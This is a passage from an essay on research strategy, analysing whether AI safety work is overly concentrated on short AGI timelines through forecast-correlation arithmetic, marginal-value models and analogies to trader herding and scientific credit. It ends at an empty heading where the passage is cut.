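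McAleese's count dates from September 2025 and the Summit survey from February 2026, so this evidence can't explain how people chose their work before those dates. If the field was already concentrated on short timelines by then, its members were relying on earlier evidence, on one another's views, or on the argument that early scenarios deserve extra effort even if they are unlikely. The survey may also be out of date and understate how many of its respondents now expect AGI soon.

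### Telling shared evidence from copying

Agreement alone cannot separate the two explanations, because both make people's errors similar. Suppose each of 59 forecasters is typically wrong by σ years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/59).

If σ is 5 years and the errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by about 8 months. If ρ is 0.5, it will typically be wrong by about 3.6 years, which makes the average of all 59 forecasts only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. The calculation is the same whether the forecasters copied each other or all read the same misleading report.

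The difference matters when correcting the error. If people base their view on the same evidence, a flaw in that evidence gives all of them a reason to reconsider. If they copied the view from others, many will not know which evidence it depends on, and some will have contrary evidence that they have never mentioned.

A better survey could start with Greenblatt's distinction, asking each person what date they would give on their own evidence and what date they would give after taking other people's views into account. If the first answers are widely spread and the second are tightly bunched, deference is producing much of the agreement. If both sets are bunched around the same years, shared evidence is the better explanation. Since people find it hard to separate their own evidence from other people's views, the organisers would do better to collect the first answers before an event like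 the Summit and the second ones after it. They could also ask each person for their main sources, to see how many of those sources lead back to METR.

The timing of forecast changes can also help distinguish people who judge the evidence themselves from those who copy others. People who judge new evidence themselves should change their forecasts soon after it comes out, by different amounts depending on what they believed before. Those who copy should change theirs after a prominent person does, even in months with no important news. A correction to the evidence would separate the two groups more clearly. If METR lowered its estimate of 1.9, forecasters who had relied on the number should lengthen their timelines at once, while those who had followed Kokotajlo would wait until he changed his.

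Comparing the field's forecasts with those of people outside its social circle who have seen the same evidence would also help. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is unsuitable for this because its respondents differed from the Summit's respondents in their information, their interests and the question they answered. A fairer test would be to give the METR report to academics with no ties to AI safety organisations and record their forecasts before and after they read it.

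All of these tests measure beliefs. To measure effort, funders could record which timelines each grant would be useful in and whether timelines contributed to any rejection. The reprogenetics researcher's story could then be compared with hundreds of other cases. Researchers could also be asked what they would work on if they became convinced that AI would arrive ten years later than they now expect. Those who would continue the same project are not betting on short timelines, even if they predict short timelines in a survey.

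## When does extra work on short timelines stop being the best use of effort?

Extra work on short timelines stops being the best use of effort when one more year of work would do more good elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate this in 2015. Even a complete record of who works on which timelines would not show whether the field has put too much effort into short ones. For example, under some plausible assumptions, 60 percent of researchers is exactly the right share to prepare for a scenario with a 30 percent probability.

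### The value of one more year

Nobody knows how much work it will take to make advanced AI safe. Suppose it could take anywhere from 10 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and each of the five tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain the true amount. Raising total effort from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, as does raising it from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The chance of success therefore grows with the logarithm of effort. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.09 percentage points if the total would otherwise be 100, but only about 0.009 if it would be 1,000.

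For a scenario with probability p, the value of an extra year of work today is then proportional to

p × n / r.

Here r is the total effort the scenario will receive before anyone needs a solution, and n is the relevance of today's work compared with work done just before AI arrives. n tends to be lower for late scenarios because people planning for a distant date have to guess what AI systems will look like by then. The formula treats success as equally valuable in every scenario.

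Cotton-Barratt compared his early scenario, which ends in 2035, with a late one covering the following 50 years. Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, supplied the estimates.

| Comparison | Range of estimates | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of early scenario ÷ late | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early ÷ late | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
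| Total effort received, late ÷ early | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |

At the medians, an extra year of work on the early scenario was worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much as one on the late scenario. The early scenario was less than a quarter as likely, but it received so little of the total effort that extra work on it was still worth more.

The estimates were very uncertain. The result is 0.12 using the lowest figure in every row and 153 using the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion.

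The result also implies that the early scenario loses its advantage if effort on it rises 3.3-fold and nothing else changes. Beyond that point, it is crowded. Suppose the early scenario was going to receive 100 researcher-years and the late one 1,000. An extra year is equally valuable in both once the early total reaches 330, which takes 230 added years. If the added work comes out of the late scenario, moving about 173 years is enough to reach the balance point.

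But the limit depends on forecasts. The Summit survey's median date for AGI, 2033, falls within Cotton-Barratt's early period, though the definitions differ somewhat. Someone who now thinks the early and late scenarios are equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1. If the other medians still held, an extra early year would be worth 15 times as much as a late one, and early effort could grow 15-fold before losing its advantage. A large shift into early work since 2015 could therefore be a sensible response to new information.

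In 2015, Cotton-Barratt guessed that too few people would choose such work. It is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on a project that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. Toby Ord, who commented on drafts of that paper, now worries that too many people in the field may be choosing it.

### When work attracts more work

The calculation above assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. But a researcher may train students or write a paper that persuades others to join the field. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite extreme, that all growth comes from earlier work.

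In this growth model, the total work on each scenario rises exponentially. Somebody who raises the total so far by 1 percent also makes it 1 percent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1 percent adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is a thousand years or a million, so it no longer matters how much time is left for the total to grow. If people have already done h years of work on a scenario, one more year raises the total by a fraction 1/h, and its value is proportional to

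p / h.

The median estimate was that the late scenario had already received 3 times as much work as the early one. An extra year of work on the early scenario is then worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as a year on the late one, so work on the late scenario is worth about 50% more.

One model fixes the number of later researchers, so today's contribution to a late scenario is a small part of a large total. In the growth model, today's work attracts later researchers, who multiply that contribution. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two, and noted that the growth model favours the late scenario by assuming that growth never levels off.

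He concluded that people preparing for a late arrival should mostly try to attract attention and more work. On this view, a technical paper written today for AI systems of the 2040s will compete with many later papers, while a good training programme could produce some of the people who write them. If too many people work on short timelines, the resulting shortage of recruitment and teaching might therefore do more harm than the shortage of long-range technical papers.

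### How to divide 100 researchers

An invented example shows how far a field can lean towards preparing for early AI before that work becomes crowded. Suppose N researchers are available now, and F more will join only if AI comes late. AI comes early with probability p. The two scenarios have equal stakes, work on each has logarithmic returns, and work on one does not help with the other.

If x of the current researchers work on the early scenario, the late one ends up with N − x + F. The field should choose x to maximise

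p ln(x) + (1 − p) ln(N − x + F).

At the best value of x, moving one more person makes no difference, so

p / x = (1 − p) / (N − x + F), which gives x = p(N + F).

If this is more than N, all current researchers should work on the early scenario. The table uses N = 100 and p = 0.3.

| Researchers who arrive later (F) | Best number on the early scenario now | Eventual number on the late scenario |
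| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 70 |
| 50 | 45 | 105 |
| 100 | 60 | 140 |
| 233 | 100 | 233 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

If no newcomers are expected, the best division of the 100 people already here matches the probabilities, with 30 percent preparing for AI to arrive early and 70 percent for it to arrive late. If 100 newcomers are expected, the same percentages apply to all 200 people, so 60 should prepare for an early arrival and 140 for a late one. The newcomers can only help with a late arrival, so all 60 have to come from the people already here. Once more than about 233 newcomers are expected, all 100 people already here should prepare for an early arrival, even though AI will probably come late.

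At F = 100, with 60 people working on the early scenario, nobody could do more good by moving, though the field might look crowded to someone who knew only that 60 people were working on a 30 percent possibility. If 90 people were working on the early scenario, an extra researcher would do about 1.9 times as much good on the late one. If only 30 were, in line with the probability, an extra researcher would do about 2.4 times as much good on the early one. Concentration on short timelines is therefore evidence of crowding only when combined with an estimate of how many people will arrive later.

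Current researchers can also count as later arrivals, since they can change projects if AI does not come early. Suppose a fixed group of 500 people know that AI will arrive in either 10 or 20 years, with equal probability. They should all spend the first 10 years preparing for the earlier date, because if AI does not arrive then, all 500 will have another 10 years to prepare for the later one. The formula gives the same answer, with 500 people now, 500 later and p = 0.5. This holds only if they lose nothing by waiting 10 years to start preparing for the later date.

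### Are short timelines still neglected?

Two people have disagreed online about how to judge in practice how neglected a timeline is. One, then a fairly new assistant professor at Cambridge, was defending academic careers in AI safety against the objection that AI would arrive too soon for them. He wrote that people often focus on the timeline that seems most likely and forget to ask where their work would make the most difference. Because so many people made this mistake in favour of short timelines, he thought those timelines might be less neglected than they seemed. He added that people might be "just screwed" if AI arrived early, which would make somewhat later timelines easier to influence.

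A commenter replied that short-timeline work is the more neglected kind. If the field kept growing at its current pace, a world in which AI took 20 years to arrive might receive nearly 1,000 times as much work as one in which it took 5, so even a very popular short-timeline project would be part of a small total effort.

The professor was describing how people divided their attention at the time, while the commenter was comparing all the work done before AI arrives. Neglectedness, as used here, depends on that total, so the commenter had the better argument on this point. But the figure of 1,000 depends on extraordinarily fast growth. If the amount of work done each year grows at a constant rate, the totals compare as follows.

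| Growth in yearly effort | Total over 20 years ÷ total over 5 years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 42 |
| 40% | 191 |
| 57% | about 1,000 |

McAleese's counts of AI safety staff imply growth of roughly 30 to 45 percent a year. If the 1,100 people he counted in 2025 grew by 57 percent a year for 20 years, there would be about nine million. It is hard to believe the field would have that many human researchers, although AI systems could eventually do much of the work.

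The commenter's overall estimate was more modest, at a factor of 10 per decade. Each decade of delay would make an extra unit of work 20 times less valuable because the problem would be less neglected, but would also make the problem twice as tractable. Another participant guessed 3 to 5 per decade, though he did not think 10 was crazy. Over 15 years, a factor of 3 per decade becomes about 5, and a factor of 10 becomes about 32. Both favour the early scenario unless it is much less likely than the later one.

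The professor's point about being "screwed" holds however neglected the early scenario is. Suppose everyone knew that making AI safe would take at least 10,000 researcher-years, and an early arrival allowed only 2,000. One more researcher-year would achieve nothing. The commenter replied that this requires unusual confidence about how hard the problem is, or a belief that success in an early scenario is almost impossible. Someone whose estimate of the difficulty could be off by several factors of ten should still expect diminishing returns. This is a good answer for people with moderate views about risk, but it does not persuade someone who thinks an early arrival is almost certainly fatal.

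In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney explains how beliefs about risk can favor preparing for either short or long timelines. People who think catastrophe is unlikely may believe that most of the danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, and prepare for that. Those who think catastrophe is very likely may focus on longer timelines, because they believe the worlds that survive are probably ones where AI came late, and they want to work where success is possible.

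An S-shaped curve for the chance of success illustrates the second argument. On a standard curve, a little work that raises a 50 percent chance by 2.5 percentage points would raise a 5 percent chance by only about 0.5 points. So even if short timelines are more dangerous, extra work on them may not do more good.

### Greenblatt and Ord

Greenblatt thinks that most people in the field, or at least most of its best talent, should focus on short timelines. In a reply to Ord, he estimated about a 25 percent chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. He also thinks short timelines have higher scenario leverage, partly because they are more neglected. Plans for them are easier to target because less will have changed, and he thinks riskier worlds usually offer more chances to reduce risk. He adds that people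 may think better about concrete, nearby problems.

Greenblatt expects work aimed at an early arrival of AI to remain fairly useful, and to do little harm, if AI comes late. One reader questioned whether the harm would be small, arguing that AI companies use the possibility of an early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward themselves. Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for research on detecting dangerous behaviour than for building a more capable AI system to study its safety, because building that system could bring the danger closer.

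Ord agrees that the world should do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he thinks that people already working on the AI transition probably undervalue projects that need five or more years to pay off. His example, in his Forethought essay, is a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the expected value it would have with no deadline.

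The neglect of short timelines also counts against the book, as Ord acknowledges, and he thinks it can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. Slow projects can also grow. Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, a group for people who pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined.

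A rough calculation shows how far apart the two positions are. Suppose early work does three units of good if AI comes within five years and none if it comes later, while a five-year project is useful only if AI comes later. With Ord's 20 percent chance of AI within five years, the slow project is the better choice if it does more than 0.75 units of good in the late scenario, since 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 × 0.75. With Greenblatt's 50 percent, it has to do more than 3 units. If early work also does one unit of good when AI comes late, those thresholds rise to 1.75 and 4.

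So Ord can recommend many slow projects while accepting that early work gains a lot of value from being neglected, and Greenblatt can turn down the same projects without thinking them worthless. They disagree partly because they define their thresholds differently. Greenblatt's 50 percent refers to the automation of AI research, while Ord's threshold is more demanding. If the two thresholds are several years apart, a project may still prove useful after Greenblatt's date.

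Trevor Levin tries to allow for this in the newsletter Multiplier, where he argues that people should plan around the timing of the most important decisions about AI. Many of these may come after AI research is automated, and some may already have happened. His table starts with rough shares that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. Levin then multiplies them by his own guesses about how much leverage each scenario offers, adapted from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

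| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier for scenario leverage | Share after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin uses these weights to judge a two-year master's degree in public policy. He supposes that a student would do no other work in 2027 and 2028, and would then have 40 percent more impact each year until the end of 2036. By the unweighted shares, the degree is slightly better than starting work immediately, scoring 1.4 × 45 = 63 against 60. With the weights, it scores about 61 against 87. Starting work immediately scores higher whenever the multiplier for the years before 2029 is above 1.2, so even a small bonus for early work makes the degree the worse choice.

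This also makes the conclusion sensitive to crowding. If enough people move into early work to lower the multiplier from 3 to 1.1, the degree becomes the better choice again. Levin doubts that the field's division of effort is very far from his weighted shares. But those shares work better as a guide for one person deciding what to do next than as a target for the whole field, because part of the multiplier is a bonus for neglect, which should shrink as people move into the neglected work.

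Another reader of Ord's essay objected that the field was not hedging well against AI arriving early. The reader thought too many people were trying to make AI systems share human goals, which may be impossible to do within a few years, and too few were trying to delay dangerous AI. The reader also thought that much research on other problems made sense only if AI came late. People who agree that the field should prepare for AI possibly arriving soon can therefore still disagree about which projects count as preparation.

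### Different answers for researchers and funders

In their Forethought note on scenario leverage, MacAskill and Mia Taylor give separate answers for work to prevent an AI takeover and work to make the future better if no takeover happens, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in its probability multiplied by how good the future would otherwise be. The value of work on improving the future is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens, since a takeover would make the improvement useless. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60 percent in an early scenario and 80 percent in a late one, the same improvement is worth a third more in the late one.

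| Aim | Resource | Timelines with the highest scenario leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent an AI takeover | Work by well-informed people who can start now | The shorter end of 2 to 10 years |
| Prevent an AI takeover | Money | The longer end of 2 to 10 years, around 2035 |
| Improve a future without takeover | Work or money | More than 10 years |

The best timelines to target can differ for work and money because different things limit them. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, funders will have little time to train new people or start organisations, and will find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well, but experienced researchers and policymakers can be useful immediately. By 2035, funders would have had time to build up more projects and might be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour that people can safely control. A field could therefore devote too few experienced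 people and too much money to short timelines.

For takeover work, MacAskill and Taylor also had to estimate how good the future would be in each scenario. They multiplied the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving enough influence with people who have good values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or cooperation. For 2027, Taylor's estimates were 76, 97, 57 and 50 percent, which give 0.21. For 2035, they were 80, 96, 65 and 55 percent, which give 0.27, making the 2035 future worth about 29 percent more. MacAskill's figures were much lower, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but the relative increase was larger, at 54 percent.

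In the example with 100 researchers and 100 newcomers, if success in the late scenario is 30 to 50 percent more valuable, the best number of people to have on the early scenario falls from 60 to between 44 and 50. That is still more than the early scenario's 30 percent probability alone would justify.

These are rough guesses, and Taylor and MacAskill say that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have found that the earliest scenario had the most valuable future. Their distinction between types of work is more useful than the exact percentages. Greenblatt accepts part of that distinction, since he says the counterargument he takes most seriously is that much of the field should be improving the future, and that such work has higher scenario leverage on long timelines. He currently disagrees with both claims but is very unsure.

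Age and position matter too. Delaney thinks that people at leading AI companies or in important government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, while high-school students should plan for longer ones, even if they all share the same forecast. For the field as a whole, he tentatively suggests preparing for AI to arrive around the date by which one gives it a 30 percent chance of having arrived. On Ord's forecast, that date falls between 2031 and 2038. Someone with Ord's views who followed this advice would therefore shift towards short timelines, but would not plan for 2027.

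### Four numbers that change the answer

The allocation example starts with 100 researchers now, 300 more who join later, and a 30 percent chance that advanced AI arrives early. Under these assumptions, all 100 current researchers should prepare for an early arrival. Each row below changes only one assumption, to show how much the best division depends on it.

| Change | Best number on the early scenario |
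| --- | --- |
| None | 100 |
| The chance of an early arrival is 15%, not 30% | 60 |
| 100 researchers arrive later, not 300 | 60 |
| Success grows with the square root of effort | 62 |
| A quarter of the weight in the late scenario goes to work that must start now | 63 |

A field with all 100 people on the early scenario could therefore have the best number there or about 40 too many, depending on which row is closest to the truth.

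People in the field have put far more work into forecasting when AI will arrive than into the other three numbers. They still disagree enough to matter, but they at least publish their forecasts and revise them when new evidence appears.

Future growth in effort is harder to estimate, because past growth rates vary widely. MacAskill and Taylor say that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, 100 researchers in 2027 would become about 214 or 596 by 2035. With a 30 percent chance of an early arrival, 64 of the current 100 would go to the early scenario at the lower growth rate, and all of them would at the higher rate. The movement could also shrink or change its aims, in which case some of the expected newcomers would never join.

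The rate at which returns diminish may be the least certain of the four. Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns and warned that a different rate could change his conclusions substantially. If success grew with the square root of effort, an extra year of work would lose value more slowly as total effort rose. The tenfold difference in effort would then change the value of an extra year by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2, and his advantage of 3.3 for early work would fall to 1.04. Almost any increase in early effort would remove that advantage.

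Some work for long timelines has to start now, which limits the common argument that people should prepare for AI arriving early and turn to later scenarios if it does not. The argument holds for a technical problem that newcomers could solve just as well in 2033, but not for work whose steps must follow one another over many years. Delaney's examples are building a community and negotiating some kinds of international agreement, neither of which people can rush at the end. MacAskill and Taylor mention supporting junior politicians, who may need a decade to reach influential offices. Spending is easier to postpone than labour, because a funder can invest money and use it later, whereas a researcher cannot save this year's working hours for 2035.

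In the last row of the table, 37 of the current researchers should do this slow work. That number stays the same whether 300 or 3,000 people join later, because they arrive too late to do it.

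## What takes the place of a price when researchers choose a direction?

Even if researchers knew the best way to divide their field's effort, they would have to reach that division through many separate decisions. Traders can see a price when they make such decisions, but research directions have no price, which is probably the most obvious objection to comparing them with crowded trades.

A research direction has no price, so researchers cannot overpay for it as Stein's traders can for an asset, and there is no overvaluation to correct. The only harm from a research crowd is the loss of the good its members would have done elsewhere.

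A high price can warn traders off an asset if they know what it is worth. Researchers get no such warning, so they are in much the same position as traders with an unanchored strategy. Those traders can mistake a crowd for good news, and researchers could too if the signal they use instead of a price also rises as more people join.

### When everyone switches at once

In the earlier example, there are 100 researchers now, 100 more will join only if AI comes late, and there is a 30 percent chance that it comes early. Suppose 30 of the current researchers are preparing for an early arrival. Dividing probability by people as before, an extra person is worth 0.3/30 = 0.010 on the early scenario but only 0.7/170 = 0.004 on the late one, which has the other 70 plus the 100 who join later. Each of those 70 can correctly conclude that switching would do more good.

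| People on the early scenario now | People eventually on the late one | Value of one more on the early scenario | Value of one more on the late one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 170 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 60 | 140 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

If people switch one at a time and everyone sees the new count, the switching stops after 30 moves. If all 70 switch in the same month, an extra person becomes worth more than twice as much on the late scenario. The field ends up slightly worse off, by the measure it is trying to maximise, than if nobody had moved, even though each person made a sensible choice given what they could see.

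The 70 could avoid this without a price if they knew how many others were considering the move. Since 30 should switch, each could switch with probability 3 in 7, and the early group would usually end up with 52 to 68 people. But few people would choose a career at random, and someone who has spent a year retraining will not want to move back.

### Studying what others study

People may also join a crowd knowingly because they profit from it. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990 working paper; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 1992) shows how this can happen among rational traders.

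In their model, an asset's final value depends on two unknown facts, and each trader has time to study only one. The traders then place their orders, but half go through later than the rest, so the price adjusts in two steps to what the traders know. Everyone sells on a fixed date, which may come before or after the asset's true value becomes public.

Suppose a share costs 100, and a trader learns that strong sales make it worth 104. If she can hold the share until the company publishes its sales, she will get 104 whatever other traders do. She would prefer that nobody else study the sales, because rival buyers would push up the price she pays. But if she has to sell next week, before the figures come out, she gains nothing from being the only one who knows, since the price will still be 100. She needs others to learn the same thing and buy after her.

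When traders can wait for the truth to come out, they spread out. If the two facts are equally informative, half the traders study each, which also makes the price as accurate as possible. When they all have to sell before the truth comes out, they all study the same fact. An even split cannot last in that case, because once one trader switches to the other fact, the smaller group can no longer profit from what it knows.

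Froot and colleagues calculated examples with 20 traders for cases in between. With a 25 percent chance that the truth came out before the sale, the traders split evenly. With a 5 percent chance, most studied the same fact and earned less than they would have with an even split, though none could earn more by switching alone. With a 0.5 percent chance, most could end up studying something unrelated to the asset's value. The paper quotes a currency trader who could not risk being "five steps ahead of everybody else".

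### Do short grants have the same effect?

For a researcher, the date of sale might be the next grant application or job interview. Froot and colleagues suggest that fund managers may have short horizons because they have to prove their skill to clients or bosses, and a promise of gains in ten years would hardly justify a high salary now. Similarly, reviewers will judge the work of a researcher on a one-year grant before anyone knows whether it made AI safer, so it helps if other people have already cited it or used its methods. Work in a popular direction is more likely to be cited or used that soon. A researcher with a permanent post can wait for recognition and has more to gain from working where there are few rivals.

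The pressure to follow others depends on how soon researchers can show that their work is useful. A better test for deception in current AI systems might succeed within months, even if nobody else works on the problem. A theory intended for the systems of the 2040s will go through many reviews before anyone can tell whether it is useful, and until then its author depends on other people's opinions. If the comparison with traders is right, short grants should put the most pressure on researchers who are preparing for advanced AI to arrive late.

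This is an inference from a model of traders, and there seems to be no study comparing the topics AI safety researchers choose on short and long contracts. Reviewers can also judge an unusual idea on its merits. Similarly, in the model, herding disappears if the next buyers intend to hold the asset until the truth comes out. Those buyers want to know both facts, so a trader can profit from having studied either. A funder with broad expertise and a long horizon could have the same effect on research.

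### Credit for being first

Researchers also compete for credit, which can lead them to choose different directions. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who can use one of two methods to find the structure of a molecule. They all choose method I because they agree it is more likely to work. If only method II can find the answer, nobody finds it.

In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist may have better odds with the less promising method because fewer people are using it.

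In one version, a method used by n people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their probabilities. The table shows the result for 100 chemists if p is 0.6 for method I and 0.3 for method II, and k is 0.05 for both.

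| How the chemists choose | Method I | Method II | Chance that somebody succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone uses the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Each maximises their own chance of the prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| A planner divides them | 57 | 43 | 83% |

The selfish chemists do almost as well as the planner, but they still put 15 too many people on method I, because each newcomer ignores how joining lowers the chances of those already there. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, reach a similar conclusion about research and development in competitive markets. They find that too much effort goes into the most rewarding problems and that people tackle them too soon. In an earlier draft, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017) say this happens because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner could charge people to work on it and raise the charge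 as it became crowded, so the charge would act as a price.

A prize can completely fail to spread researchers across methods if a method needs many people before it shows any promise. Suppose each method reaches its full chance of success with 30 people, and a few people achieve very little. If all 100 chemists use method I, each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize, while a chemist who switched alone would have about a 0.1 percent chance. Nobody has a reason to switch alone, even though a good division would raise the chance of success from 60 to 90 percent. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, eight people who switched together would each have a chance of about 0.66 percent, and others would then want to join them. Kitcher's remedy is laboratory directors who can move a whole team. An AI safety funder could do much the same by hiring a team for a neglected direction instead of waiting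 for individual applicants.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by the philosopher Michael Strevens, argues that science already has a suitable prize in the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it, however close others were. He argues that the rule divides effort efficiently when later successes add little to the first. That is true of finding a molecule's structure, but it is less clear in AI safety, where a second safeguard may be very valuable if the first one fails. The rule also discourages people from repeating others' experiments, according to *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), so a wrong result may stand for longer.

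### What credit requires

Kitcher's chemists need to know how many people use each method and how each method's chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens without this knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, and scattered them over a map where greater distance meant harder communication. When each scientist could see only about a third of the map, most chose the easier project, though a good division would have put most on the harder one. Nobody chose the harder project when they could see less than about an eighth of the map.

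The simulated scientists counted only the colleagues they could see, so they underestimated how many were working on the easier project. Real scientists might try to estimate the total from the people they know, but Muldoon and Weisberg point out that those people tend to work on similar things, and that few scientists know the size of their whole field. In another test, the simulated scientists could see everyone but disagreed about how difficult the projects were, and up to 12 percent of the 500 chose the wrong project, again mostly the easier one.

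Credit is also less winner-take-all than in these models. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) studied 1,611 races in which separate teams independently worked out the structure of the same molecule, usually a protein. The paper that came second received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner, or 44 percent of their combined total. If the penalty for coming second is this small, fear of it should do less to keep researchers out of a crowded direction.

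But scientists may respond to a larger penalty than the real one. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a scooped paper to lose 59 percent of its citations. This fear doesn't necessarily lead researchers to choose less crowded projects. A review on the legal site Jotwell describes a companion study in which the structures that could do the most for a scientist's reputation attracted the most teams, who then rushed their work.

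The penalty for coming second is probably smaller still in AI safety. Two teams working out a protein's structure are looking for the same answer, but two papers on detecting deception rarely address exactly the same question, so both can claim to be first at something. Credit also depends on who hears about the work. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider argue that people credit whoever they first associate with a discovery. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a model of segregation, although James Sakoda had published a more general one first. In a small field where many people know each other, a well-connected group's favourite topic may offer a better chance of credit than other topics, even when it is crowded.

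### Signals that rise with the crowd

Citations can make a crowded direction look more attractive. Suppose every paper cites five papers from the year before. In a direction that produces 100 papers every year, each paper gets an average of five citations the following year. In a direction that grows from 100 papers to 200, the first 100 get an average of ten, even if the work is no better. This advantage lasts only while the direction keeps growing. A newcomer who chooses a direction by its citations would make the same mistake as a trader who sees a price rise caused by other buyers and assumes there was good news.

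Grant success rates can hide crowding when funders divide money between fields in proportion to the applications they receive, as some large public funders, including the European Research Council, have done. If a funder has 100 grants, and one field has 300 applicants while another has 100, the fields get 75 and 25 grants, a success rate of 25 percent in each. If 200 more people apply in the larger field, the rate falls to about 17 percent in both, so success rates give applicants no reason to prefer the less crowded field. If each field had a fixed 50 grants, the rates after that increase would be 10 percent in the larger field and 50 percent in the smaller one. That gap would be a much clearer warning of crowding, but its reliability would depend on how well the funder had judged that each field should get 50 grants.

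Salaries are an ambiguous sign of crowding because they depend on what funders want as well as on how many researchers are available. Pay should fall if researchers crowd into a direction that funders have stopped expanding, but it may rise if funders cause the crowding by spending more there, even though each extra researcher does less good.

Attention on online forums probably gives the least warning of crowding, since a popular topic has more readers who can judge a post and more people who want to discuss it. Keynes compared investors to beauty contest judges who vote for whichever face they expect the other judges to like. According to an opinion piece in Mises Daily, which is published by an institute that promotes free-market economics, economists under pressure to win acclaim choose topics in a similar way. Forum votes give writers an obvious reason to do the same.

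### Publishing who works on what

A public count of the people working on each direction would help with the problem in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations, but existing counts do not sort work by timeline.

An old count might not stop people in time. Suppose 15 people a month switch to the early scenario in the example above, and the published count is three months out of date. The early group reaches its best size of 60 after two months, but the count doesn't show this until the fifth month, when all 70 have already moved. Publishing people's plans would help more, as would estimating how many newcomers will arrive later.

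More information can also cause herding. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) assumes that each scientist chooses the project with the highest expected value. Suppose the first project in any new field is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and each later project is worth 1 more or 1 less than the one before it. If someone's project is worth 1, a follow-up has an expected value of 1, while a new field has an expected value of 0. A scientist who knows about the success will therefore follow it up. But a new field can open several lines of work, and people can drop those that go badly, so starting a new field may do more for science than for the person who starts it.

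Mandler uses an example from particle physics. By the late 1960s, much of the field had abandoned quantum field theory for a fashionable rival, while a group of fairly isolated Soviet physicists kept working on a part of quantum field theory that later became central to the standard model. Mandler's model lends some support to the case against constantly publicising which directions are doing well. It is not an argument against telling people how crowded a direction is, because it leaves out duplicated work.

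Counting citations instead of a project's own value does not reliably solve Mandler's problem. The founder of a field gets credit for what follows, but only if the field succeeds. Depending on the details, scientists who pursue citations may start too few new fields or too many.

### A large funder as planner

A funder that pays for much of a field could set the division itself. In the switching example, it could pay for 30 of the 70 moves and then stop. If more than 30 good researchers applied, it could choose among them by lot. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies* (2018) reports that at least three research funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation, have begun using partial lotteries for riskier, more exploratory work. One argument for these lotteries is that nobody can predict which projects will succeed.

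In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens says that the US National Science Foundation has only a tiny fraction of the power that an ideal planner of science would need. AI safety depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which may have much more of that power. But a planner has to know the same things as Kitcher's chemists, and its mistakes would affect most of the field.

Suppose the true chance of an early arrival is 30 percent, but a single funder puts it at 50 percent. Under the allocation formula, that funder will assign all 100 researchers to the early scenario, as in the simultaneous switch. Now suppose five funders with 20 researchers each put the chance at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. If each divides its own researchers in the same proportions it would use for the whole field, they assign 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 researchers to the early scenario. The total is 60, the best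 number, although only one funder had the right probability.

Five funders who consult the same few forecasters would lose this advantage, and some evidence already suggests that people in the field defer to one another about timelines. A dominant funder can therefore reduce crowding or cause it. Before it tries to move researchers, it would do well to find out how many of them chose their current direction to suit its views.

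### Prizes and markets

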